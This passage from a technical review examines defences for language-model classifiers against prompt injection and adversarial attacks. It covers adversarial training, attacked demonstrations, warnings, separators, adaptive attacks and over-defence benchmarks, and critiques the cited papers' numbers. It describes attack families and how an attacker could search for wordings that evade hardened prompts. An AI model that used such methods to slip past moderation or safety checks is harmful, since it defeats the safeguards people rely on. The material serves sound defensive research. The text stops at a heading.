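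Training against optimised injections would be more thorough but would take far more computation. Gong and colleagues estimate that including GCG would take 31,928 GPU-hours, about 6,400 times as many as their ordinary fine-tuning. *SecPO* (2026) uses a search that needs less computation. One language model proposes several injections for each training example, another scores how well they work on the model in training, and SecPO keeps the best one for the next round. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. The resulting injections are public, so other defenders can train on them without repeating the search, but the injections will not be adapted to the weaknesses of their own model.

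### Adversarial training on embeddings

A defender can also avoid searching for words by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. Unlike a word, a number can change by a tiny amount in the most damaging direction, so a few gradient steps replace a long search. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe the method as used against jailbreaks. First it finds the worst permitted shift for a harmful request $x$:

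$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings, $y$ is a harmful response, and $\epsilon$ is the furthest that any one token may move. The method then changes the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\right].$$

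The first term favours the safe response $\tilde y$ over the harmful response $y$. The second keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary requests $u$ and answers $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For a classifier, $\tilde y$ would be the correct label and $y$ would be the label the attacker wants.

The shifted embeddings usually match no real word, so it is puzzling that the method protects against jailbreaks written in words. Fu and Wang try to explain this with a simplified model of ICL.

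### Theory of robust in-context learners

In this simplified setting, each demonstration is a list of numbers $x_i$ with a numerical label $y_i$, generated by a hidden rule $y_i = w^{\top}x_i$. The model has a single layer of linear attention and has to predict the value for a query $x_q$. In the simplest case its prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x_q),$$

so every demonstration votes for its own label, with more weight if it resembles the query.

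The formula shows why any guarantee needs a limit on the attacker. If an attacker raises the similarity between the query and one of ten demonstrations from 1 to 1,001, and that demonstration has label 1, the prediction moves by 100. Fu and Wang cite a 2025 result by Anwar and colleagues that an attacker who can change a single demonstration without limit can make such a model predict anything.

Fu and Wang train the model with bounded shifts to the embeddings of the demonstrations, then let an attacker change the text of the last few demonstrations. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error and show that this bound falls as the shifts used in training grow. The bound is lowest when the embedding matrix doesn't stretch inputs too much or too little in any direction. Adding a penalty for uneven stretching improved the balance between robustness and usefulness on six real language models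 under six jailbreak attacks. This supports the penalty, though reducing the upper bound doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls.

Fu and Wang also summarise a 2025 study by Kumano and colleagues that is more relevant to someone who runs many classifiers. It shows that adversarially pretrained transformers rely more on robust features, which still predict the label after an attack, so they can handle new tasks robustly without further adversarial training. If this held for language models, a provider could adversarially pretrain a model once, and every ICL classifier built on it would benefit.

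#### Capacity and the number of demonstrations

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, ask how much adversarial change an in-context learner can tolerate. The worst-case error is at most

$$\mathcal{L}_0 + C_1\,\rho\,(d/m)^{1/2} + C_2\,\rho^2 N^{-1/2},$$

plus a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$. Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error without an attack, $\rho$ is the size of the change, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $m$ is the dimension of each attention head (their measure of capacity), and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. From this they derive two rules:

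$$\rho_{\max} \propto \sqrt{m}, \qquad N_\rho - N_0 \propto \rho^2.$$

Under the first, a model with four times the capacity tolerates twice as large a change. Under the second, doubling the size of the change quadruples the number of extra demonstrations needed, for example from 8 to 32.

Neither rule seems to follow from the limit over its whole range. More capacity eventually stops helping because the third term doesn't contain $m$. Extra demonstrations cannot reduce the second term, which doesn't contain $N$, and keeping the third constant when $\rho$ doubles takes 16 times as many demonstrations in total. Zhang and colleagues report checking the key derivations with a proof assistant. In a synthetic experiment with $m$ from 4 to 1,024, tolerance grew as $m^{0.453}$, close to the predicted square root, so the square-root rule may describe that range fairly well. For 21 real language models,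 they claim only qualitative agreement, and they found that a model has to be good at ICL in the first place.

#### Distance from text

These experiments differ greatly from comment moderation. The tasks are linear regression on random numbers, with no instruction, separators or label words. Fu and Wang's attacker makes limited changes to the demonstrations, which resembles ICLPoison more than an attack on the test text. Zhang and colleagues' attacker changes which regression tasks the model is given and doesn't edit any text. Neither setting includes anything like a comment that claims to be harmless or a false separator.

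Capacity here refers only to attention-head dimension. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 have the same head dimension, so the square-root rule predicts no difference between them. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, GCG attacks succeeded more often against the larger model (47.1%) than the smaller one (20.7%), although the two models differ in more than size.

### Does training against one attack protect against others?

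The most direct evidence is the poor transfer between word-level edits and injected content in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. The training in that study penalised a model whenever an attacked text scored higher than the original. For a score $s$, a text $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, the penalty has the form

$$w\,\max\bigl(0,\ s(x') - s(x)\bigr)^2,$$

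where $w$ sets the strength of the training. Training on embeddings instead used the model's normal loss on shifted embeddings.

The table gives attack success rates for rerankers. An attack using either of the two kinds of edit succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place within 512 steps. An attack that inserted a sentence succeeded if the unrelated text raised a relevant passage's score at all.

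| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Inserted sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Character and word edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Shifted embeddings | 91.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| All four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |

Training on character edits gave some protection against word edits, and vice versa, but neither helped against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that attack but made both kinds of edit slightly more successful. Shifted embeddings, the most general method in the table, had little effect on attack success in any column, but they made edits harder to find, raising the average number of steps for character and word edits from 122 to 168.

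The rates for edits are high partly because the attacker could try 256 candidates at every step. Combined training more than doubled the average number of steps for character and word edits, to 273, which would matter on a site that detects repeated attempts. It also made the rerankers slightly better at their ordinary task. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores did little to improve robustness.

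Reward models, which score the quality of chatbot answers, were an exception to the poor transfer. Training them on inserted text lowered the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 85.0%. The study tested trained scoring models, not ICL classifiers, and its inserted sentences were unrelated to the task rather than false claims about the label. Still, the results suggest that adversarial training generalises only within a family of attacks, which fits SecAlign's success against optimised injections not seen in training. The combined model protects more broadly because it was trained on more families, so a defender still has to know which ones to include.

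### Longer reasoning before the answer

A model can also spend more computation on each text. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, January 2025) tested whether this makes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to attack. The researchers had o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks or telling them what to expect. In many cases, the attack success rate fell towards zero.

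In one set of tests, the model had to solve arithmetic problems while the attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. The attacker could fill a marked part of the prompt with many false examples, much as a Template attack adds false demonstrations. But the instructions told the model to ignore that part. A classifier cannot follow such a rule because it has to read the attacker's text to label it.

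More reasoning gave mixed results when the correct behaviour was open to interpretation. Attackers could often word a harmful request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reduce their success rate. In some settings, a little extra reasoning helped the attacker at first, possibly because the model needed some computation to follow what the attacker wanted. Sarcasm, quoted insults and film reviews with one complaint among many compliments are similarly ambiguous for a classifier.

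Zaremba and colleagues say that a model needs to separate the parts of its prompt, have clear rules, know them, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. They say that their work concerns only the last of these. The Template attack exploits weakness in separating the parts of the prompt, so there is reason to doubt that reasoning alone would stop it. Reasoning also adds proportionally more computation to classification than to most other tasks, because the model may write hundreds of words before a one-word label.

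Evidence from newer models is mixed. The Meta-SecAlign paper reports results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which reason before answering, and the older GPT-4o, which does not. When the models used software tools, injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5, 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 20.4% against GPT-4o. On SEP, a benchmark of ordinary instructions with some data to process, GPT-4o was the least vulnerable, at 37.4%, compared with 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models also differ in training and in their providers' own defences, so these results can't isolate the effect of reasoning. However, the SEP tasks are more similar to classification, and the two reasoning models did worse on them.

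## Combining defences into one prompt

A defender who cannot retrain the model can still put several defences into the same prompt. He and colleagues had reason to try this because none of their three defences worked against every attack. Attacked demonstrations (AdvDemo) stopped most Fake Claim and Needle attacks on several tasks but no Template attacks. Warnings did little, and random separators did nothing. In their abstract, they say that a joint recipe mitigates all three attacks while reducing accuracy by less than 5 points, but their results don't support this.

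Defences are easier to combine when they protect different parts of a system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests four layers in systems where several AI agents pass messages to one another. Digital signatures protect the messages, a sanitiser cleans input from outside tools, limited permissions restrict what each agent may do, and an anomaly detector looks for attacks the other three miss. Together they lowered the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%, and added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. Signing a message is unlikely to interfere with cleaning a tool's output. In an ICL prompt, however, the demonstrations, the warning and the separators are all part of one string, so each can change how the model responds to the others.

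### What goes into a joint recipe

Most recipes reserve 10% of the 32 demonstrations for each attack, which gives three examples each of Fake Claim, Template and Needle and leaves 23 clean ones. They then add a warning, random separators of 6 or 10 characters, or both.

As with AdvDemo alone, the padding in the Needle examples makes the prompt much longer. With the strongest setting of each attack, the 32 demonstrations contain 83 texts.

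The recipe also changes the balance of labels. Every attacked demonstration in a toxicity prompt is labelled "toxic", as are about half of the clean ones, so roughly 20 of the 32 demonstrations have that label. This could make the model more likely to answer "toxic" whatever the test text contains.

He and colleagues also built a tool that applies the recipes automatically. It takes an existing ICL prompt and some optional settings, and returns a hardened prompt. By default, it uses the joint defences that did best in their tests. They describe the tool only briefly and give no results for prompts outside their three tasks. The best settings differed from task to task, so the default is at most a starting point for a new task.

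### Results of the joint recipes

The table lists all eleven recipes from He and colleagues. "Accuracy lost" is in percentage points on clean text. The last three columns give the reduction in ASR, followed in brackets by the share of attacked texts that the defended classifier catches. As before, these shares assume that the undefended classifier's recall is the baseline. The paper explicitly defines only the medium warning, so the short warning and the positions are the most likely reading of its recipe codes.

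| Task | Defences | Warning | Accuracy lost | Fake Claim | Template | Needle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | None | – | – | – (26%) | – (0%) | – (5%) |
| Toxicity | AdvDemo + warning | Medium, both places | 3.8 | 61.6 (88%) | 0.8 (1%) | 63.6 (69%) |
| Toxicity | AdvDemo + separators | – | 7.0 | 9.8 (36%) | 0.0 (0%) | 94.8 (100%) |
| Toxicity | All three, costlier | Medium, before demonstrations | 11.6 | 57.2 (83%) | 93.6 (94%) | 94.8 (100%) |
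| Toxicity | All three, cheaper | Medium, before test text | 4.2 | 53.4 (80%) | 0.0 (0%) | 94.8 (100%) |
| Illicit promotion | None | – | – | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (48%) |
| Illicit promotion | AdvDemo + warning | Medium, before demonstrations | 3.5 | 54.7 (55%) | 0.0 (0%) | 52.3 (100%) |
| Illicit promotion | AdvDemo + separators | – | 19.9 | 63.3 (64%) | 61.5 (62%) | 52.3 (100%) |
| Illicit promotion | All three, costlier | Medium, before test text | 11.0 | 82.0 (82%) | 100 (100%) | 52.3 (100%) |
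| Illicit promotion | All three, cheaper | Short, both places | 7.1 | 30.1 (30%) | 32.3 (32%) | 52.3 (100%) |
| Sentiment | None | – | – | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| Sentiment | AdvDemo + warning | Medium, before demonstrations | 5.0 | 100 (100%) | 0.0 (0%) | 100 (100%) |
| Sentiment | AdvDemo + separators | – | 0.0 | 11.9 (12%) | 1.4 (1%) | 45.1 (45%) |
| Sentiment | All three | Short, both places | 2.5 | 99.8 (100%) | 52.8 (53%) | 100 (100%) |

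AdvDemo with a warning is the most dependable pair. Its reductions against Fake Claim and Needle are larger than those of AdvDemo alone on every task, even though its demonstrations must cover three attacks instead of one. The gains are between 4 and 11 points on toxicity and illicit promotion. The pair has almost no effect on Template attacks.

The perfect scores against Needle call for some caution, because several recipes catch more toxic comments buried in harmless text than the undefended classifier catches when the comments appear alone. The model may again be treating the padding as a warning sign, or flagging more text of every kind. He and colleagues give no false alarm rate for any recipe, so their results don't show how often these recipes would flag long harmless posts.

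### The claim of protection for under 5 points

Six of the eleven recipes lose 5 points or less. Against the Template attack, they reduce ASR by 0.8, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 1.4 and 52.8 points. Only the sentiment triple helps substantially, and 42.5% of attacks still succeed against it, down from 95.3%.

On the two moderation tasks, the recipes that stop the Template attack reduce accuracy by 11.6 points for toxicity and 11.0 points for illicit promotion, both more than twice the limit. He and colleagues recommend the toxicity triple with the smaller accuracy loss, saying it combines strong robustness with an acceptable loss, but it catches none of the Template attacks. On illicit promotion, both triples exceed the limit.

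He and colleagues acknowledge in their results that strong protection often loses more points than their limit allows. But in their discussion they say that some configurations bring attack success close to zero with a loss of less than 5 points, and they recommend recipes with random separators as a measure with little loss. Five of the eight recipes with random separators lose 7 points or more. In their introduction, they also say that AdvDemo with a warning reduces Fake Claim on sentiment by 97.2%, while the table gives 100%. This difference is harmless, but like the unsupported 99.1% for random separators, it suggests that parts of the text describe different results from those in the tables.

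The evidence suggests that a defender can stop most Fake Claim and Needle attacks on toxicity and sentiment while losing 5 points or less. Within the same limit, a defender can stop all Needle attacks and about half of Fake Claim attacks on illicit promotion. Defending against all three attacks on a moderation task meant losing about 11 points.

#### Were the Template attacks stopped by accident?

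Part of the protection against the Template attack could be a by-product of flagging more harmless passages, as it probably was for AdvDemo with random separators on illicit promotion. Clean accuracy limits how large this effect can be. On a balanced test set,

$$\text{false alarm rate} = 100 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy},$$

with all figures in percent, and recall cannot exceed 100. The costlier toxicity triple has an accuracy of 78.8%, so it flags at most 42.4% of harmless comments. The attack used only passages that the undefended classifier had passed, which are 92.4% of the total, so accidental flagging could stop at most 42.4 / 92.4, or 46%, of the attacks. The recipe stopped 94%. The same calculation gives 46% for the costlier illicit promotion triple, which stopped all of them, and 17% for the sentiment triple, which stopped 53%.

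These three recipes therefore stopped more attacks than accidental flagging could explain, assuming that the model flags a passage about as often inside an attack as on its own. The cheaper illicit promotion triple may have had no real effect, because it stopped only 32% of attacks and accidental flagging could stop up to 38%.

### How the defences affect each other

For Fake Claim, the three defences do not work independently, and adding one can make another less effective. The table shows how much ASR falls as defences are added to AdvDemo.

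| Task | AdvDemo alone | With separators | With separators and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 57.6 | 9.8 | 53.4 or 57.2 |
| Illicit promotion | 43.8 | 63.3 | 30.1 or 82.0 |
| Sentiment | 89.5 | 11.9 | 99.8 |

Adding random separators almost cancelled the protection against Fake Claim on toxicity and sentiment, and adding a warning restored it. This is surprising because warnings alone had reduced the attack's success by at most 8.8 points on toxicity and not at all on sentiment. Against the Template attack on toxicity, random separators did nothing alone or with AdvDemo, but one of the two combinations of three defences caught 94% of attacks.

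Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, explain that two defences can conflict when the later one overrides the earlier one's changes or removes something the earlier one depends on. They studied defences for trained models against different risks, such as poisoning and privacy leaks. A common rule of thumb is that defences are compatible if they act at different stages, for example one on the training data and one on the finished model. In 30 combinations that nobody had tried before, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 36%, compared with 50% for guessing. Duddu and colleagues got 86% by checking directly for the two kinds of conflict. All three ICL defences act at the same stage, so they would count as incompatible under the rule of thumb.

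Protection against Fake Claim may have weakened because the separators overrode the attacked demonstrations. These demonstrations teach the model to pair a deceptive text with its true label, and unfamiliar separators may make that pairing harder to learn. But the model evidently still learned from its demonstrations, because it lost no clean accuracy on sentiment and caught every Needle attack on toxicity.

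Another possibility is that an ordinary "Answer:" signals more clearly than a random string that a judgment comes next. With a random string, the model might rely more on the words just before it, which is where a fake claim at the end of the text would be. This would explain why results worsened more on Fake Claim than on Needle, but not why the separators helped on illicit promotion.

The warning's sudden effect could be due to a threshold, since the classifier outputs only the more probable label. Suppose a fake claim lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.02, and that the warning and AdvDemo with random separators each multiply the odds of "negative" by 8. Either one alone raises the probability to 0.14, so the answer is still "positive". Together they multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 0.57, which changes the answer to "negative". Defences that look useless when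 tested separately can therefore look strong in combination, even if neither alters the effect of the other.

He and colleagues tested none of these explanations.

#### Combinations that are missing

Two missing tests make the interactions harder to interpret. He and colleagues report no results for a warning with random separators but without AdvDemo. They also report none for AdvDemo alone with examples of all three attacks, so the first two columns in the table above differ in their demonstrations as well as their separators. The different demonstrations are unlikely to be the whole cause, because AdvDemo with a warning used the same mix of examples and worked well against Fake Claim.

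Gaps like this are common because the number of combinations doubles with every added defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests defences one at a time and then all together. This design can show whether the full set works, but not which of its defences are necessary.

Accuracy losses don't add up either. On illicit promotion, AdvDemo alone lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and random separators of 10 characters lowered it by 1.5, but the pair lowered it by 19.9. The recipe codes leave out minor settings, so this pair may have included the tags around the test text, which lowered accuracy by 13.6 points on their own. Adding a warning to the pair reduced the loss to 11.0 points, although the same warning in the same place had lowered accuracy by 5.5 points when used alone.

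#### More caution or better discrimination

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, offer a way to predict which combinations will cost the most. They studied chat models that accept images, and measured how each defence changed the average probability of a refusal:

$$\text{shift} = \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{defended}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{undefended}}(x)].$$

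They calculated this average separately for harmful and harmless requests. If both averages rise by about the same amount, the defence has only made the model more cautious, but if the gap between them widens, the model has become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Reminders to be responsible and demonstrations of refusals mostly made the models more cautious. Combining several such defences, or combining them with safety training, made the models safer but less helpful. Combining one of them with a defence that rewrites the request balanced safety and helpfulness better, because rewriting helped the models recognise harmless requests.

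Warnings and attacked demonstrations are the closest equivalents of the cautious kind, so combining them would probably produce more false alarms. That could explain the accuracy losses, but so could missed toxic comments or invalid answers. Reporting the changes in false alarms and missed toxic comments for each recipe would show the cause.

### Why the recipes need fresh data

He and colleagues chose these recipes by trying a range of settings. They split the toxicity and illicit promotion data into training and test texts, and mention no third set for choosing the settings. If they chose the recipes by their results on the test texts, the reported figures are likely to overstate how well the defences work.

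The single-defence experiments used nine versions of the warning and six versions of the random template, which gives 54 possible triples for each set of demonstrations. Suppose that all 54 have a true loss of 6 points, measured with a standard error of 1 point. Each would then have about a 16% chance of showing a loss of 5 points or less, so eight or nine would appear to meet the limit. He and colleagues do not say how many settings they tried. Their toxicity triple with the smaller loss is 0.8 points below the limit, or eight comments out of 1,000.

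A recipe can carry over poorly to another task. The toxicity triple with the smaller loss and the illicit promotion triple with the larger loss have the same listed settings. This recipe loses 4.2 points on toxicity and stops no Template attacks, while on illicit promotion it loses 11.0 points and stops all of them. The sentiment triple has the same listed settings as the illicit promotion triple with the smaller loss, but on sentiment the recipe is over the limit and stops only 30% of Fake Claim attacks.

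Similar combinations can perform very differently even on the same task. The two toxicity triples differ in the position of the warning and in one additional attacked demonstration, probably of the Template attack, yet one catches 94% of Template attacks and the other catches none. Each recipe has only one result, so it is unclear how much of this gap comes from the settings and how much from the random choice of examples.

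A defender should therefore fix one recipe and test it once, with several random draws of the demonstrations, on texts that were not used to choose it. The number of harmless texts should be chosen separately, because measuring a false alarm rate of around 16% to within 2 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,300 of them.

### How a moderator might choose

Suppose a moderator has to choose between the toxicity recipes for a forum that receives 10,000 comments, of which 9,700 are harmless and 300 are disguised toxic comments, 100 for each attack. Because He and colleagues give no false alarm rates for the recipes, assume that each one leaves recall on undisguised toxic comments unchanged and that all lost accuracy comes from false alarms. Each point of accuracy lost then adds 2 points to the undefended false alarm rate of 7.6%.

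| Recipe | Toxic comments missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 269 | 737 |
| AdvDemo + warning | 143 | 1,474 |
| AdvDemo + separators | 164 | 2,095 |
| All three, cheaper | 120 | 1,552 |
| All three, costlier | 23 | 2,988 |

AdvDemo with separators does worse in both columns than the triple that needs less compute, so the moderator can rule it out. The choice among the remaining options depends on how many false alarms the moderator considers as bad as one missed toxic comment.

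On a forum that deletes flagged comments automatically, false alarms silence ordinary users, so the moderator might count one missed comment as equal to 8 false alarms. The triple with fewer false alarms then has the lowest weighted error total, at 120 × 8 + 1,552 = 2,512, compared with 3,172 for the other triple and 2,889 for no defence. On a forum for children where staff check every flagged comment, the moderator might count one missed comment as equal to 20 false alarms. The triple with fewer missed comments then does better, with 3,448 against 3,952. The two triples have equal totals at about 15 false alarms per missed comment, and below about 5.5 the moderator would do better with no defence. He and colleagues' 5-point limit would have excluded the triple with fewer missed comments on both forums.

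The answer also depends on the attackers. If all 300 learn that only the Template attack gets past the triple with fewer false alarms, and switch to that attack, the triple misses every one of them and still produces 815 more false alarms than no defence. The moderator then has to choose between the triple with more false alarms and no defence, and that triple is worth using if a missed comment is at least as bad as 8 false alarms.

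## Testing a defence against attacks it was not built for

The forum's attackers could switch only between three known attacks, and the moderator had examples of each. Real attackers can also invent new ones. Before calling a defence general, researchers need to test it on kinds of attack they did not use to design it, on attacks made to beat it, and on harmless text that looks like an attack. They also need to repeat the tests on several models and report how uncertain the results are.

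### Withholding a whole family of attacks

AdvDemo's test texts use different comments from its demonstrations but the same kind of attack, so the results show only that the defence works on new comments when the demonstrations already include that kind of attack.

A leave-one-family-out test would show whether the defence also works against a way of disguising text that it was not built for. The table sets out a proposed test of this kind, not yet published as an experiment, for a toxicity classifier with 32 demonstrations.

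| Prompt | Fake Claim examples | Template examples | Needle examples | Clean examples | Attacks to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake Claim withheld | 0 | 3 | 3 | 26 | Fake Claim |
| Template withheld | 3 | 0 | 3 | 26 | Template |
| Needle withheld | 3 | 3 | 0 | 26 | Needle |
| Nothing withheld | 2 | 2 | 2 | 26 | All three |
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | All three |

The first four prompts each have six attacked examples, so they differ only in which attacks the examples show. A simple score is the share of the protection that remains when the family is withheld:

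$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{no defence}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{withheld}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{no defence}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{nothing withheld}}}.$$

Suppose Fake Claim has an attack success rate of 62% without a defence, 5% when the prompt includes examples of the attack, and 50% when the prompt leaves them out. The reductions are 57 and 12 percentage points, so 21% of the protection (12/57) remains without the examples. This percentage is meaningless when the defence fails even with examples of the attack, as AdvDemo does against the Template attack, so papers need to report the underlying rates too.

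The rest of the prompt must not contain information about the withheld attack. The long warning describes all three attacks, so the researcher would have to delete the part about the withheld one. They would also have to choose the wording, positions and separators without looking at results for that attack.

Three attack families are a small test, and two of them overlap. Template and Needle both add harmless passages, so examples of one might help against the other without helping against different kinds of attack. Including word edits and hidden characters would make the test more varied. Another option is to freeze a defence and test it on attacks that appear later. For example, DARD dates from 2024, so the three *ICL-Evader* attacks from 2026 would be a fair test of it.

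Testing against a withheld attack can also show that a defence makes a model more vulnerable. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared the chat model Qwen3-4B with a version trained further for safety. The safety training lowered the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request. But it raised the rate from 36% to 67% for GCG, which searches for a string of odd characters. A test with only the rewriting attack would not have shown this increase.

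How well a defence works can also depend on the subject of the texts. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors that screen messages for prompt injection. One detector, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught nearly all attacks in most conditions but only 43.5% of those in texts about computer code. A moderation defence tested on forum comments could likewise miss more attacks in product listings or song lyrics.

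### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. A defence tested only on attacks that already existed tends to look better than it is, because its designer could see those attacks, which were made without knowledge of the defence.

He and colleagues tested each defence against the attack settings that had worked best on the undefended classifier. Let $s(a, d)$ be the success rate of attack setting $a$ against defence $d$, and let $a_0$ be the best setting when there is no defence. Then

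$$s(a_0, d) \le \max_a s(a, d),$$

so the test can understate what an attacker could achieve against the defence but cannot overstate it. Suppose one wording succeeds 70% of the time without a defence and 5% with it, while another succeeds 60% and 40% of the time. The test reports 5%, but an attacker who tries both wordings will use the second and succeed 40% of the time.

The smallest useful adaptive test would repeat the search for the attack's best setting with the defence in place. For Fake Claim, He and colleagues tried 96 settings per task, combining six wordings, eight numbers of claims and two positions. Running all of them on the 500 toxic test comments takes 48,000 classifications per defended prompt. The researcher should pick the strongest setting on one half of the comments and measure it on the other half, because the best of 96 results will be partly due to luck.

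An attacker could do this search without sending the site any messages. Llama 3.1 8B is free to download, and He and colleagues have published the tool that builds their hardened prompts. The attacker would not know which demonstrations the site had drawn or which random separators it used, but could look for text that gets past many prompts of the same kind. A fair test should give the attacker the method and keep only the random choices secret.

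#### Which defences have faced one

*ICL-Evader* tested AdvDemo, warnings and random separators against fixed attacks only. The test of DARD was partly adaptive, because the word-editing attacks that Yu and colleagues used respond to the classifier's output. However, these attacks are general-purpose, and nobody adapted them to exploit DARD's retrieval of attacked examples. An adaptive attacker might write a text that makes the retriever pick unhelpful demonstrations. ICLShield's main results are for backdoor attacks published before it. An attacker who knew about it could try to poison the demonstrations so that the similarity rule picks harmless but useless examples.

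Defences for chatbots and assistants have been tested against adaptive attacks more often. Self-reminders held up fairly well in these tests, while the perplexity filter failed completely. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including spotlighting, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

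Given that figure, a low ASR against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The figure is not an estimate for AdvDemo or DARD, because none of the 12 was built for an ICL classifier. An attacker on a moderated site also has an easier goal than one who wants a chatbot to carry out a particular action, since any text that gets the label "harmless" will do.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

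Over-defence means flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack. On a moderated site, it might affect someone who writes "this is not an advert" under a genuine recommendation, a teacher who posts a quiz with its answers, or anyone who pastes text from a web page with hidden formatting. He et al. recommend watching for unusually long messages and for formatting tags in unexpected places, which would catch some attacks but also flag some of these harmless posts.

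This problem barely affects accuracy on ordinary clean text. If 5 of the 500 harmless comments in the toxicity test set contain a claim that they are harmless and a defence flags all 5, accuracy over the 1,000 test comments falls by only half a percentage point, even though the same defence would flag every harmless comment of this kind on the site.

#### NotInject

Researchers have built tests for over-defence in detectors of prompt injection. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks. They looked for such words by ranking every word by frequency, once in ordinary text and once in known attacks, and calculating

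$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w),$$

where $R_b(w)$ is the word's rank in ordinary text and $R_m(w)$ its rank in attacks. If "ignore" were the 4,000th most common word in ordinary text and the 40th in attacks, the difference would be 3,960, which makes it a strong candidate. A language model and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the rest, with 113 sentences each for one, two and three trigger words.

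The table gives the share of texts that several detectors classified correctly.

| Detector | NotInject texts passed | Ordinary harmless texts passed | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
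| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

ProtectAIv2 shows why the separate test matters. It wrongly flags about 14% of ordinary harmless texts but 43% of those in NotInject. Every NotInject text is harmless, so a detector that passed everything would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 comes close to that score but misses most attacks. A NotInject score is therefore useful only alongside the share of attacks caught, and the 50% expected from random guessing, which Li and Liu compare ProtectAIv2's score with, is a poor baseline.

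Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard. When they added 435 generated attacks in formats that were rare in its training data, such as tables and emails, the share of attacks it caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the share of NotInject texts it passed fell from 75.2% to 64.3%. AdvDemo's attacked examples could easily have the same side effect.

Li and Liu then fed the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens and trained the detector again from scratch. The retrained detector let through 87.3% of the texts in NotInject and caught slightly more attacks. They say this method needs no over-defence dataset. But the same language model wrote both the training texts and NotInject, following the same instructions, so part of the gain may come from their similarity.

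#### Harmless text from other sources

Shire and Kim tested detectors on harmless prompts made for the benchmark and on harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. Training on harmless examples that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on the benchmark prompts, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Adding more training examples of the same kind did not close the gap.

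One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data, yet it flagged about a third of the harmless public prompts. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) They also varied each detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a text, but no threshold on any of the three detectors they trained gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and false alarms on at most 10% of the public prompts. At the threshold that gave the best compromise, the strongest detector still flagged 22.6% of these prompts on average. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke mistakes, so the figures do not predict how often a detector would flag ordinary messages.

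Shire and Kim also describe CAPTURE, a later benchmark that tests both detection and over-defence within particular subject areas and finds many missed attacks and false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports much better NotInject results for guard models, which screen messages sent to a chatbot. Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. But a model can pass NotInject simply because it seldom flags prompt injection, as LlamaGuard3 does.

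#### Harmless twins

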